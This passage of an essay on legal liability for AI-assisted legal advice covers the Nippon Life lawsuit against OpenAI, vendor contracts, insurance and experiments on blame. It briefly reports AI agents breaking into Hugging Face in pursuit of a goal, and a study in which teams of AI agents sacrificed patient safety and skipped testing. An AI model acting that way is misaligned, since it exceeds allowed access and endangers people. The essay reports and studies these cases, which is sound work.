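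On the third claim, Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, identifies two relevant Illinois laws. One, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed people from practising law. The other, from 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services. The 1917 law seems the obvious choice against a company, but Nippon did not use it. Kalish thinks the case would be easy if a friend had given Dela Torre the same help, because the exemption for people who represent themselves does not cover friends. The case is harder with software, for much the same reason that it is unclear who is conducting litigation in England when an AI agent files the claim.

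### Whether OpenAI knew or intended anything

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its argument that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". The company said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool, and that it was up to the judge in her cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also argued that ChatGPT predicts likely sequences of words and therefore cannot have the knowledge or intent that interference and aiding an abuse of process require.

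Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself, because the same filing praises ChatGPT as a helpful tool that advances access to justice. These positions are more compatible than Kalish suggests, since a legal textbook can help people represent themselves without intending anything. OpenAI's bigger problem is that Nippon is suing the company rather than the chatbot, and a company can know and intend things through its staff.

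Nippon argues in its reply that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, showed that it intended to interfere by how it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. The complaint describes automated safety checks, usage logs and human reviewers who assess samples of ChatGPT's work, but it does not allege that anyone at OpenAI read her conversations. If automatic logging counted as knowledge, OpenAI would "know" about every contract its users mentioned, and the knowledge requirement would mean very little. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking so that it could collect their data. Even if that is true, it does not show that OpenAI wanted Dela Torre to break a settlement.

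The two sides also disagree about whether software can have intent. Nippon cites Stanford scholars who found that AI agents persist, adapt and strategise in ways the law associates with intent. OpenAI replies that the question is whether the system *desired* the outcome. Nippon then filed a motion citing OpenAI's own account of a 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In that account, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and said they had acted on what they knew. The incident is weak evidence of intent in Dela Torre's case, because the agents were carrying out a long technical task, whereas ChatGPT was answering her questions in early 2025.

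The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, according to Kalish, and no ruling on OpenAI's motion appears to have been reported by early December. A ruling that lets the case continue would mean only that OpenAI could be liable if Nippon proves its allegations.

### Who would benefit if Nippon won

Dela Torre, who took the advice, is not a party to this case. Nippon was on the other side of the settlement, so a win would compensate Nippon for bad advice given to its opponent.

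Suppose Emily Roberts settles for $40,000, asks a chatbot a week later whether that was too little, and sues again on its advice. If Nippon's theory succeeded, the other driver's insurer could try to recover its legal costs from the chatbot's developer. Roberts would get nothing from that case, and might have to pay the insurer's costs herself if a judge sanctioned her. She would need her own claim, based on something other than interference with contract, because she chose to sue again.

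There is still a case for letting opponents sue the developer. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that such complaints should be directed at the people who misuse ChatGPT. But a self-represented person may have no money, and courts are often reluctant to punish someone who did not know better. If neither the user nor the developer pays, the opponent bears the cost, despite having had no say in the use of the tool.

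### Suing over the design of the product

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon should have brought a product-liability case. A product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A court would then ask whether OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to refuse tailored legal conclusions, or at least to state which facts and local rules it did not know. It would not have to decide whether software can practise law or intend anything. The essay also argues that a manufacturer cannot excuse a dangerous design with a disclaimer.

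This fits the facts better than unlicensed practice does, but the essay overstates some of them. It says courts found that dozens of Dela Torre's filings served no legitimate purpose, though this is Nippon's allegation. It also says that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's bar-exam marketing led her to believe ChatGPT could act as her lawyer. The complaint gives ChatGPT's bar-exam score but does not allege that she had heard of it.

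The proposed alternative, a chatbot that refuses all tailored legal conclusions, could not have told Dela Torre that her signed release had almost certainly ended her claim. A less restrictive chatbot that gave her this warning before drafting any motion might have helped her more.

The essay treats a later change in OpenAI's terms as an admission. According to Nippon Life, OpenAI amended its terms in October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, but the essay dates the change to October 2024. The date matters because Federal Rule of Evidence 407 may bar evidence of the change if it came after most of the chats. That rule generally stops a plaintiff from using a later precaution to prove that a product was defective.

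A bigger obstacle is that Nippon lost only money. In *Moorman v. National Tank* (1982), the Illinois Supreme Court held that people generally cannot use product-liability law to recover purely financial losses. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* calls the legal setup in Nippon's case identical to that in two cases Meta lost in March 2026, but neither verdict shows that a company can recover its legal fees because somebody else used a badly designed product. New Mexico won $375 million under a consumer-protection statute, and a California jury awarded a user $6 million for harm to mental health.

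The rule on financial loss would also block most product-liability claims over settlement software. The baker who accepted $150,000 for a claim worth $300,000, for example, lost only money. *Moorman* has an exception for negligent misrepresentation by a business that supplies information to guide other people's transactions, and a company selling case valuations is arguably in that business. The baker would still have to show that the vendor was careless and that he relied on its figure, although he may have heard the figure only through his lawyer.

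### Clients who bring AI advice to settlement talks

Dela Torre consulted a chatbot after settling, but many people now do so before they have a lawyer. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) cites a survey by the legal software company Clio, in which nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. Davies, a practising lawyer, sometimes receives 20 pages of AI research from a client with one question.

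The lawyers who spoke to Law360 about settlement said that clients' use of AI had made cases harder to resolve by raising expectations and bringing inaccurate or irrelevant case law into the discussion. They are describing their own frustrations, and some of those clients may have been right to doubt a low recommendation. Davies points out that a chatbot can summarise the law correctly and still mislead a client who leaves out an important fact, a problem that better legal research will not fix. If Roberts never mentions an old back injury, even an excellent system may value her claim too highly.

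Some lawyers now charge for the extra work created when clients use AI. LawFuel's *The AI-Armed Client Sees Lawyers Rewriting Their Fee Agreements* (2026) reports that Tania Waterhouse, an Australian tax lawyer, has added an "AI slop clause" to her retainer agreements for clients who run her work through AI. The barrister David Marks, who once received what he called "300 pages of nonsense", reserves the right to pause a matter until he and the client agree on the cost of assessing such material. Both examples come from tax work, but the same terms would suit a long settlement negotiation.

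It is fair to charge for work the client has created, but a fee may lead clients to hide what the chatbot told them. A lawyer who knows that Roberts has a figure of $300,000 in mind can explain why it is too high. If Roberts keeps quiet to avoid the fee, the lawyer may see her keep rejecting sensible offers without knowing why.

A client who uploads her lawyer's advice to a chatbot also risks having to disclose it to the other side. The New York court in *Heppner* held that a represented defendant's AI chats were not privileged. *Designed to Cross* reports that on the same day, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a plaintiff's ChatGPT-assisted litigation materials. The essay reconciles the two rulings by pointing out that the Michigan plaintiff was acting as her own counsel. If other courts agree, a represented client like Roberts would have less protection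 than a litigant without a lawyer. If she pasted her lawyer's advice into a consumer chatbot, the insurer might be able to learn the lowest offer she would accept.

The client usually bears the loss when a chatbot's advice leads them to refuse a good offer. Suppose the baker's lawyer recommends accepting $280,000, but the baker follows a chatbot's advice to hold out for $500,000, loses at trial and pays $60,000 in costs. He has no good complaint against the lawyer, who gave sound advice and had to follow his decision. OpenAI's consumer terms in early 2025 limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid over the previous year. For a subscriber paying $20 a month, that is $240.

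### What State Farm's lawyer thought the software checked

Lawyers who buy specialist tools can also misunderstand them. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa, describes an episode involving court filings in Los Angeles in August 2026. The homeowner Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga was suing the insurer State Farm over the repair of her fire-damaged house. Her lawyers told the court that they could not find some of the cases State Farm had cited. Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, reviewed the papers and reported seven nonexistent citations across eight filings, along with wrong case names and invented quotations.

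Robinson had used Irys, an AI platform built for legal work. She said she mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations internally. Irys's current documentation describes a case search that runs on CourtListener, a free legal database, and a separate tool for checking citations. Brinsa notes that the documentation does not establish which features Robinson had or used. It is also unclear whether anyone at Irys led her to believe the software did more than it did.

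Vendor liability depends partly on why Robinson believed the platform checked every citation automatically, though she could have looked up the seven cases in any event. If a salesperson told the firm it did, the firm might have a claim for misrepresentation. If Robinson only assumed it because the product looked professional, she is in much the same position as the lawyers who trusted ChatGPT.

Davies cites a study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in which three specialist research tools gave incorrect or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. The researchers ran those tests in 2024 and the tools have changed a lot since, so the rates are weak evidence about products on sale now. But a lower error rate does not solve Robinson's problem. If she believes software has already checked a citation, she has less reason to check it herself, so she may miss a rare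 error.

A lawyer could make the same mistake with a valuation. Roberts's lawyer might wrongly believe that Predict.Law's $133,000 estimate already allows for the chance of losing. If that chance is 50%, the claim is worth $51,500 after trial costs, but the lawyer would advise Roberts to refuse a $70,000 offer she ought to take. The software would have worked as designed, and the opponent would have no reason to point out the mistake.

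### What a vendor's contract leaves with the law firm

Contract terms largely determine what a firm can recover from a vendor. In the consumer terms that applied in early 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT "as is" and told users to check its output and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI later changed the terms. OpenAI said it had not changed how the model behaves. Oliver Roberts, who co-leads the AI practice at the law firm Holtzman Vogel, called the change "just a shift in liability" and was unsure it would work as a defence.

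These terms can bind Dela Torre, who accepted them to use ChatGPT, but not Nippon, which never agreed to them. Similarly, a business software contract between a vendor and a law firm limits what the firm can claim but does not bind the firm's client, who is not a party to it.

Business software contracts vary, and large customers can negotiate them. The table applies a common pattern to the firm that advised the baker. It does not describe any one legal vendor's terms.

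| Clause | Common form | Effect on the baker's firm |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The software will work broadly as documented, with no promise that its output is accurate | A wrong estimate of 25% is not in itself a breach |
| Duty to verify | The customer must review the output and use its own judgment | The vendor can blame the firm for relying on the estimate |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, with lost profits and other indirect losses excluded | The firm recovers a small part of its loss, if anything |
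| Vendor's indemnity | The vendor covers claims that its product infringes intellectual property | A client's malpractice claim falls outside it |
| Customer's indemnity | The customer covers claims by others arising from how it used the product | The firm may have to reimburse the vendor if the baker sues it |

The duty to verify is reasonable for a research tool, whose citations a lawyer can look up, but much less reasonable for a valuation. The clause then makes the firm responsible for a check it cannot fully perform, while the vendor may hold the error rates that would help. A lawyer at a firm too small to negotiate these terms is quite close to Elish's moral crumple zone, although the firm could still decline to buy the product.

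Vendors have a reasonable case for capping their liability at a year's fees. A firm might pay $24,000 a year and use the tool on claims worth $50 million. If the vendor had to cover every bad settlement, it would need to charge far more or stop selling to small firms. The firm also sees the client's file and chooses how much weight to give the tool's number. These are good reasons not to make the vendor insure every outcome, but poor reasons to apply the cap when the vendor knew its model was bad at oven cases and didn't tell the firm. Courts in some states will not enforce a cap against fraud or gross negligence, so the firm might avoid it in that situation.

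Firms also take a risk when they rely on sales talk, because many contracts state that the written document is the entire agreement, which makes a promise from a product demonstration harder to enforce. Lenden Webb, the managing partner fined in *Hill v. Workday*, had accepted a salesperson's assurance about his firm's AI tool.

### What malpractice insurance covers

Lawyers' malpractice insurance normally covers clients' compensation claims for mistakes in legal work, and it pays for the lawyer's defence. A standard policy covers *professional services*, whatever tools the lawyer uses. If the baker's lawyer carelessly relied on a 25% estimate, an ordinary policy would probably cover the claim because it is still about bad legal advice.

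Policies commonly exclude fines and sanctions, so a lawyer who files invented cases may have to pay a court's penalty personally. Many also exclude deliberate wrongdoing, the return of legal fees, and liability that the firm accepted only by contract. Under that last exclusion, if the firm has promised to reimburse the vendor for claims by clients, that payment may be uninsured even though the policy would have covered a direct claim by the baker.

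Insurers began adding AI exclusions to other kinds of business insurance in 2025 and 2026. Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market and introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies cover risks such as a visitor's injury or damage to somebody's property. Lawyers buy separate cover for malpractice, so the new exclusions do not apply to the baker's claim.

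The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with a broad AI exclusion intended for several kinds of liability policy, including *errors and omissions* cover, which includes lawyers' malpractice insurance. Law firms' policies may not contain this wording, and a firm has to read its own policy and endorsements to find out. An exclusion for any claim "arising out of" the use of AI might apply even if the lawyer's own carelessness was the main cause, and few lawyers could show that no AI had been used on a file.

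An insurer can also refuse to pay because the firm gave a false answer on its insurance application. Suppose the application asks whether lawyers review all AI output, and the firm answers yes without checking. If the baker's lawyer had accepted every estimate unread, the insurer might try to cancel the coverage because the answer was false. A written AI policy that nobody followed would help the insurer's case.

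English clients are better protected than American ones. The SRA requires firms to carry insurance on minimum terms, which list the exclusions an insurer may use and do not include a general exclusion for AI. Most US states, with Oregon and Idaho the main exceptions, do not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, so an American client may win a claim against an uninsured lawyer.

### Who pays above the vendor's cap

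The effect is clearest in the version of the baker's case in which his true chance of winning was 55%. If he can prove negligence and persuade a jury that he would have won, an American court could award him $590,000. This example leaves out legal costs and assumes that the firm pays the vendor $24,000 a year, which is also the cap, and has a malpractice policy with a $1 million limit and a $25,000 deductible.

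| What happens | Insurer pays | Firm pays | Vendor pays | Baker goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer accepts the claim; vendor kept to its contract | $565,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Insurer declines; vendor broke its contract; firm can afford the rest | $0 | $566,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
| Insurer declines; vendor broke its contract; firm has only $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $24,000 | $466,000 |

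The last row is slightly optimistic because the vendor's $24,000 might go to the firm's other creditors instead of the baker. He could also pursue the lawyer who advised him, since forming a company or limited partnership generally does not protect lawyers from liability for their own malpractice, but that helps only if the lawyer has money.

In that row, the court has decided who was negligent and how much the mistake cost, so responsibility is not diluted. But the baker still goes without $466,000, which is an accountability gap. If the insurer had paid, he would have received the full award. Without its cap, the vendor might also have covered the shortfall, but only if the firm could have proved that the vendor's breach caused the whole loss.

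The baker could try to sue the vendor directly, since he never agreed to the cap. He would have to overcome the rule against recovering purely financial losses and show that the vendor had been careless. If he succeeded, the vendor could ask the firm to reimburse it under the indemnity. A solvent firm might then pay for the vendor's mistake with no insurance to cover it. If the firm had already run out of money, the vendor would have to pay the baker itself.

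## Experiments on blame when people follow AI advice

Insurance and liability caps matter only if someone decides that the baker's lawyer was careless. In an American malpractice suit, that may be a jury, which might judge a lawyer who followed software more or less harshly than one who relied on experience. Researchers have tested whether observers blame people less for following AI advice, whether a recommendation changes what people decide, and whether people feel less responsible when they share the work with something else. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and bail decisions, and no published experiment appears to have tested lawyers advising clients on settlement.

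### Blame for the adviser

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two early experiments on bail, the decision whether to release a defendant before trial and on what terms. In one, 200 people recruited online each read eight short cases, based on real defendants in Broward County, Florida, in which a judge followed advice from either an AI program or another judge. Participants rated the adviser's responsibility and assigned similarly low levels of blame and liability to AI and human advisers. They thought human advisers had more skill, more authority and more of a duty to get the result right. In the other experiment, with 194 people, the AI or a human judge made the decision alone, and blame was again similar.

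Participants did not rate the judge who followed the advice, so the study cannot show whether AI advice protects the person who acts on it from blame. It does suggest that people will blame a program about as much as a person doing the same job, even though a program cannot compensate anyone. The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general.

### Doctors who accept or reject a recommendation

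*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, is the best-known experiment on how people judge someone who receives AI advice. In March 2020, they recruited about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The analysis covered the 1,356 participants who passed the comprehension checks.

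Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in 2023. They also tested 1,358 German adults and 248 German hospital doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
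|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German figure of 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, the doctor's rating was 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended that dose, whichever dose it was. In 2023, the difference was 0.42 points, about a third as large. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common, but the measured benefit of following it fell. The drop may not reflect a change in public attitudes, though, because the later study used a different survey panel and worded its question slightly differently.

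The German doctors were more lenient than either group of lay people. They judged the high dose as reasonable as the standard one when the AI had recommended it. Expert witnesses in legal malpractice suits are usually lawyers, who may be similarly forgiving of a colleague who followed a respected tool.

### Radiologists who miss what the software found

A 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI separated the benefit of agreeing with AI from the cost of disagreeing. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 adults acted as jurors in suits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. In the brain-bleed case, the share who sided with the patient depended on what they heard about the AI:

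| What participants heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |

Agreeing with the AI helped the radiologist only slightly, and chance alone could easily produce the gap of six percentage points with at most about 260 people in each of the study's five groups. Disagreeing with the AI made the result nearly 20 points worse for the radiologist. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, thinks jurors tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and says they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

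In a follow-up study, which Penn State announced in March 2026, the AI correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist overruled it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, an early version of the paper, describes two ways of working. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of the nearly 300 mock jurors found the radiologist at fault after a single read and 53% after a double read, even though the radiologist who read the scan twice was wrong both times. Jurors seem to have given credit for visible independent thought, and a lawyer who writes down an estimate before opening the software might get some of the same credit.

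Suppose the baker's tool recommends accepting $150,000, but his lawyer advises him to refuse, and he loses at trial. This is the settlement case most like the missed bleed. Jurors could easily treat the verdict as proof that the tool was right, though one loss is weak evidence of whether a 25% estimate was accurate. The radiology results suggest that the lawyer's best reply would be to cite the tool's error rate, but the vendor may have no reliable figure.

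### A reviewer who only confirms

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) uses a setting closer to legal work. Its 300 participants, aged 18 to 35 and not legal experts, read about a legal decision that went wrong because the process gave too little weight to mitigating information. They then rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were, again from 1 to 7.

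| Who did the work | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The AI searched documents; the reviewer assessed the evidence | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| The AI recommended a result; the reviewer could inspect and change it | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| The AI did most of the analysis; the reviewer checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

These observers blamed the reviewer less when the reviewer had less control, so they did not treat the reviewer as a moral crumple zone, although the score never fell far below the middle of the scale. But they had read exactly how little the reviewer did, which a client or judge who sees only a lawyer's signature would not know. They also shifted responsibility to the AI, which has no assets, so the same judgments in a real case could widen the accountability gap.

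Liu and Li changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the chance to intervene at once, so we cannot tell from the results which of these mattered. The surviving records also do not show how the computer assigned people to the scenarios, or why 18 of the 318 candidates are missing from the analysis. The study is useful early evidence about observers in a legal setting, but it needs repeating.

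### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined whether a recommendation changes the decision itself, whereas vignettes show how people judge a decision afterwards. It used about 131,000 Kentucky bail cases from March 2011 to June 2013. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case, and could mention whether a points checklist rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The judge decided within minutes. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

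Most judges therefore received a recommendation but little new information. If recommendations only inform people, their decisions should hardly have changed. Albright's alternative is that a recommendation makes a mistake less costly to the person who follows it. In this model a judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct if released × cost of blame > chance of detention × cost of detaining.

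Suppose the right-hand side is 2, the chance of misconduct is 25%, and the harm to the judge from being blamed would be 10. The left-hand side is 2.5, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation shifts some of the blame to the legislature and the harm falls to 7, the left-hand side is 1.75 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge still puts the chance of misconduct at 25%.

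After the law took effect, release without money bail rose from 31% to about 46% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which Albright estimated they had already been using in about 80% of cases. After accounting for this requirement, Albright concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

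That is strong evidence that a recommendation can change professional decisions, but weaker evidence that it does so by reducing blame, because Albright inferred the judges' motives from their decisions. Judges may instead have accepted the legislature's view of what was right, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. A vendor's figure lacks the authority of a statute, so it might influence a lawyer less. But a law firm or insurer can make disagreement much harder than it was for the judges, who only had to say two words on the telephone. Some insurers did this with Colossus.

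Earlier research on the same law found that judges often ignored the recommendation. A report by the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The Intercept (2020) reported that an early 13-point increase in release without posting bail soon wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Albright's later study is consistent with these findings, because it covers only the first bail decision and ends two years after the change. It shows that the recommendation mattered during that time, even though many judges continued to set money bail despite it.

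### Automation bias

People with automation bias trust a machine too much to check it properly, whereas a judge who follows a recommendation in order to avoid blame may have thought about it carefully. In simulated flight tasks published in 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with an imperfect automated aid missed events that the aid failed to report. Some also followed its wrong instructions when other instruments contradicted them. In a later experiment, people made fewer of these errors when the researchers held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance.

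This suggests that responsibility dilution could make automation bias worse. But accountability does not eliminate the bias. Lawyers know they are responsible for the court papers they sign, yet hundreds have filed papers that cite invented cases. Those filings are the best evidence of automation bias among lawyers, but they cannot show how common it is, because nobody counts the false citations that lawyers catch before filing.

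Lawyers can also trust AI tools too little. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who worked in or closely with four fields. Of the two in law, one said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work, and the other objected that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert but not a risk score. Two interviews are too few to show how common these views are in the profession.

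Trusting an algorithm too little can also lead to worse decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A partner who tells associates to override valuation software more often might therefore make their advice worse. The partner would also struggle to find out, because there is no check on settled claims equivalent to seeing whether released defendants return to court.

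### Whether people feel less responsible

There is much less evidence on people's own sense of responsibility. The classic experiment, by John Darley and Bibb Latané in 1968, did not involve machines. Over an intercom, students heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% sought help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané called this *diffusion of responsibility*. A 2011 review of later experiments confirmed that bystanders help less in groups, but found the effect weaker in dangerous emergencies.

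In a 2025 *Nature* study of delegation to machines, Nils Köbis and colleagues let participants earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves, but fewer than one in five were when they could only give a machine a general goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating creates moral distance from the result. That fits with a weaker sense of responsibility, but cheating for money is very different from trusting a tool's low estimate in good faith. A closer experiment would measure how responsible lawyers felt for advice they had given with and without a tool's figure.

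### When several AI agents prepare one case

Firms can also divide case preparation among AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. The paper used "diffusion of responsibility" to describe the agents' behavior, not any feelings. None of the tasks was legal work.

In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each team had one manager and eight agents who each wrote a part. Under the instructions, the program had to catch 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Even treating only the necessary 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, and discharging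 the rest at $500 each, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap across all five models from 24 points to four, a drop of about 84%.

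The evidence for this explanation was weaker in a second programming task, which involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The gaps in that task ranged from 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The 84% also depends on the judgment of another Claude model, which read the transcripts and classified the behaviour.

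On the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole program and the power to change any part of it, along with a written safety specification. This result matters for a law firm whose policy makes everyone responsible for checking AI output, although people may respond differently from the agents.

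In Emily Roberts's case, one agent might read the medical records, another might find similar cases, a third might estimate the value, and a fourth might draft the demand letter. Each could do its own task properly while the record of her nerve injury never reached the agent estimating the value. A lawyer who checked only the demand letter would probably miss the omission.

### How far the results apply to settlement advice

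The mock-juror studies are most relevant to whether a lawyer was careless, and much less relevant to whether the client would recover anything. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, but the baker would probably find causation the hardest point to prove. In England, a judge would normally decide both negligence and causation without a jury.

Participants could also compare the doctor's decision with a standard dose, but Roberts's claim has no standard settlement figure. The experiments do not show whether jurors without such a figure would give the software's number more weight because it is the only benchmark they have, or less because they see valuation as a matter of opinion.

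McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a bail judge's mistakes are visible only after a lenient decision, because nobody can know whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. Lawyers may face a similar imbalance, because clients notice a loss at trial more easily than a low settlement.

If Albright is right about blame, software that recommends settling would do little to change lawyers' advice, since settling was already the safer advice for them to give. Software that recommends refusing a low offer could have more effect, because the lawyer could shift some of the blame for a loss at trial to the software. That would help clients whose lawyers settle too readily, provided the software's estimate of their prospects at trial was sound. If the estimate was too high, being able to shift blame would encourage lawyers to take clients to trials they should avoid.

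## Measures proposed to keep responsibility clear

Courts, legislators and legal technology writers have proposed many ways to keep a person answerable when software shapes a decision. The formal rules mostly cover court filings. Law firms and insurers could also apply the less formal measures to settlement advice, but nobody appears to have published a trial of them on lawyers advising clients to settle. The evidence for these measures comes mainly from insurers, medicine and the sanctions rulings.

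### A named owner for each recommendation

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, proposed in its interim report *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) that pleadings drafted with AI need no special rule if they name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. A firm could similarly name one person to answer for each settlement recommendation. The client would still decide whether to settle.

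Naming an owner is a remedy for responsibility dilution. The closest experimental support comes from the sepsis task, in which teams of AI agents acted more safely when one agent was in charge of safety and could change any part of the program. People may behave differently, and a firm could easily name an owner without giving that person the same power.

Wagner proposes in Colorado Lawyer that "responsibility follows authority". An associate may have authority over the advice to Emily Roberts but not over the firm's choice of software, so the firm should also name whoever approved the tool. Naming a responsible person does not work if that person can't reject the software's figure.

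### An estimate written before opening the software

A lawyer can write down the chance of winning, the likely award and the costs before seeing the tool's answer. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, but this doesn't show that the radiologist's reading would be more accurate. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues did test accuracy, by having people use an AI's help to choose healthier ingredients for meals. They followed wrong advice less often when the system made them think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice. They tended to dislike the designs that helped them most.

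The lawyer's own estimate is useful mainly because it reveals disagreement with the tool. If the baker's lawyer had written 45% before the tool returned 25%, the two estimates would have implied values $160,000 apart, which is a good reason to look for a missing engineer's report. A lawyer who saw the 25% first might have estimated 30% and not noticed the disagreement.

Busy lawyers who are asked to record their own estimate before seeing the tool's will be tempted to look at the tool first. A timestamp helps, but Predict.Law can email its figure to the firm before anyone has met the client, so the firm would have to keep that email from the lawyer who gives the advice. The lawyer's estimate may also be worse than the tool's, just as most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm. A disagreement between the two estimates should be investigated, not automatically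 settled in the lawyer's favour.

### A one-page decision record

Scott Cohen's *Agentic AI Liability*, written for ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes firms that keep audit logs of what an AI agent did and records of how people supervised it. Rovini (2026), in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, recommends a documented supervisory sign-off for court filings. The record below adapts these ideas to an invented case in which an insurer has offered Roberts $70,000 to settle, and J. Alvarez is the associate advising her.

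| Entry | What Alvarez writes | Later question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Other side's position | Insurer refused $85,000 and called $70,000 final | Would the insurer have paid more? |
| Owners | Alvarez for the advice, free to reject the software's figure; managing partner for the choice of tool | Who could have acted differently? |
| First estimate | 60% × $150,000 − $15,000 = $75,000, written before opening the tool | Did the lawyer exercise independent judgment? |
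| Inputs | Nine documents; nerve test missing from the first run, then added | Did the error come from the file or the model? |
| Tool, version and output | Version 4.2: $98,000, then $133,000 with the nerve test; both assume she wins | Can an expert reproduce the figure? |
| Known limits | No prediction of fault; vendor gave no error rate for back injuries | Was it reasonable to rely on the tool? |
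| Followed or overrode | Raised the award to $140,000 because two close precedents involved no nerve damage; claim worth $69,000; advised acceptance | Why did the advice differ from the output? |
| Review | Partner spent 40 minutes on the medical summary and output; Alvarez has 55 open cases | Did anyone have time to disagree? |
| What the client heard | Software informed the award; the 60% is Alvarez's own view; a trial could bring nothing | Did she understand the advice? |
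| Client's decision | Accepts; would choose trial only if the claim were worth $100,000 or more | Would different advice have changed her decision? |

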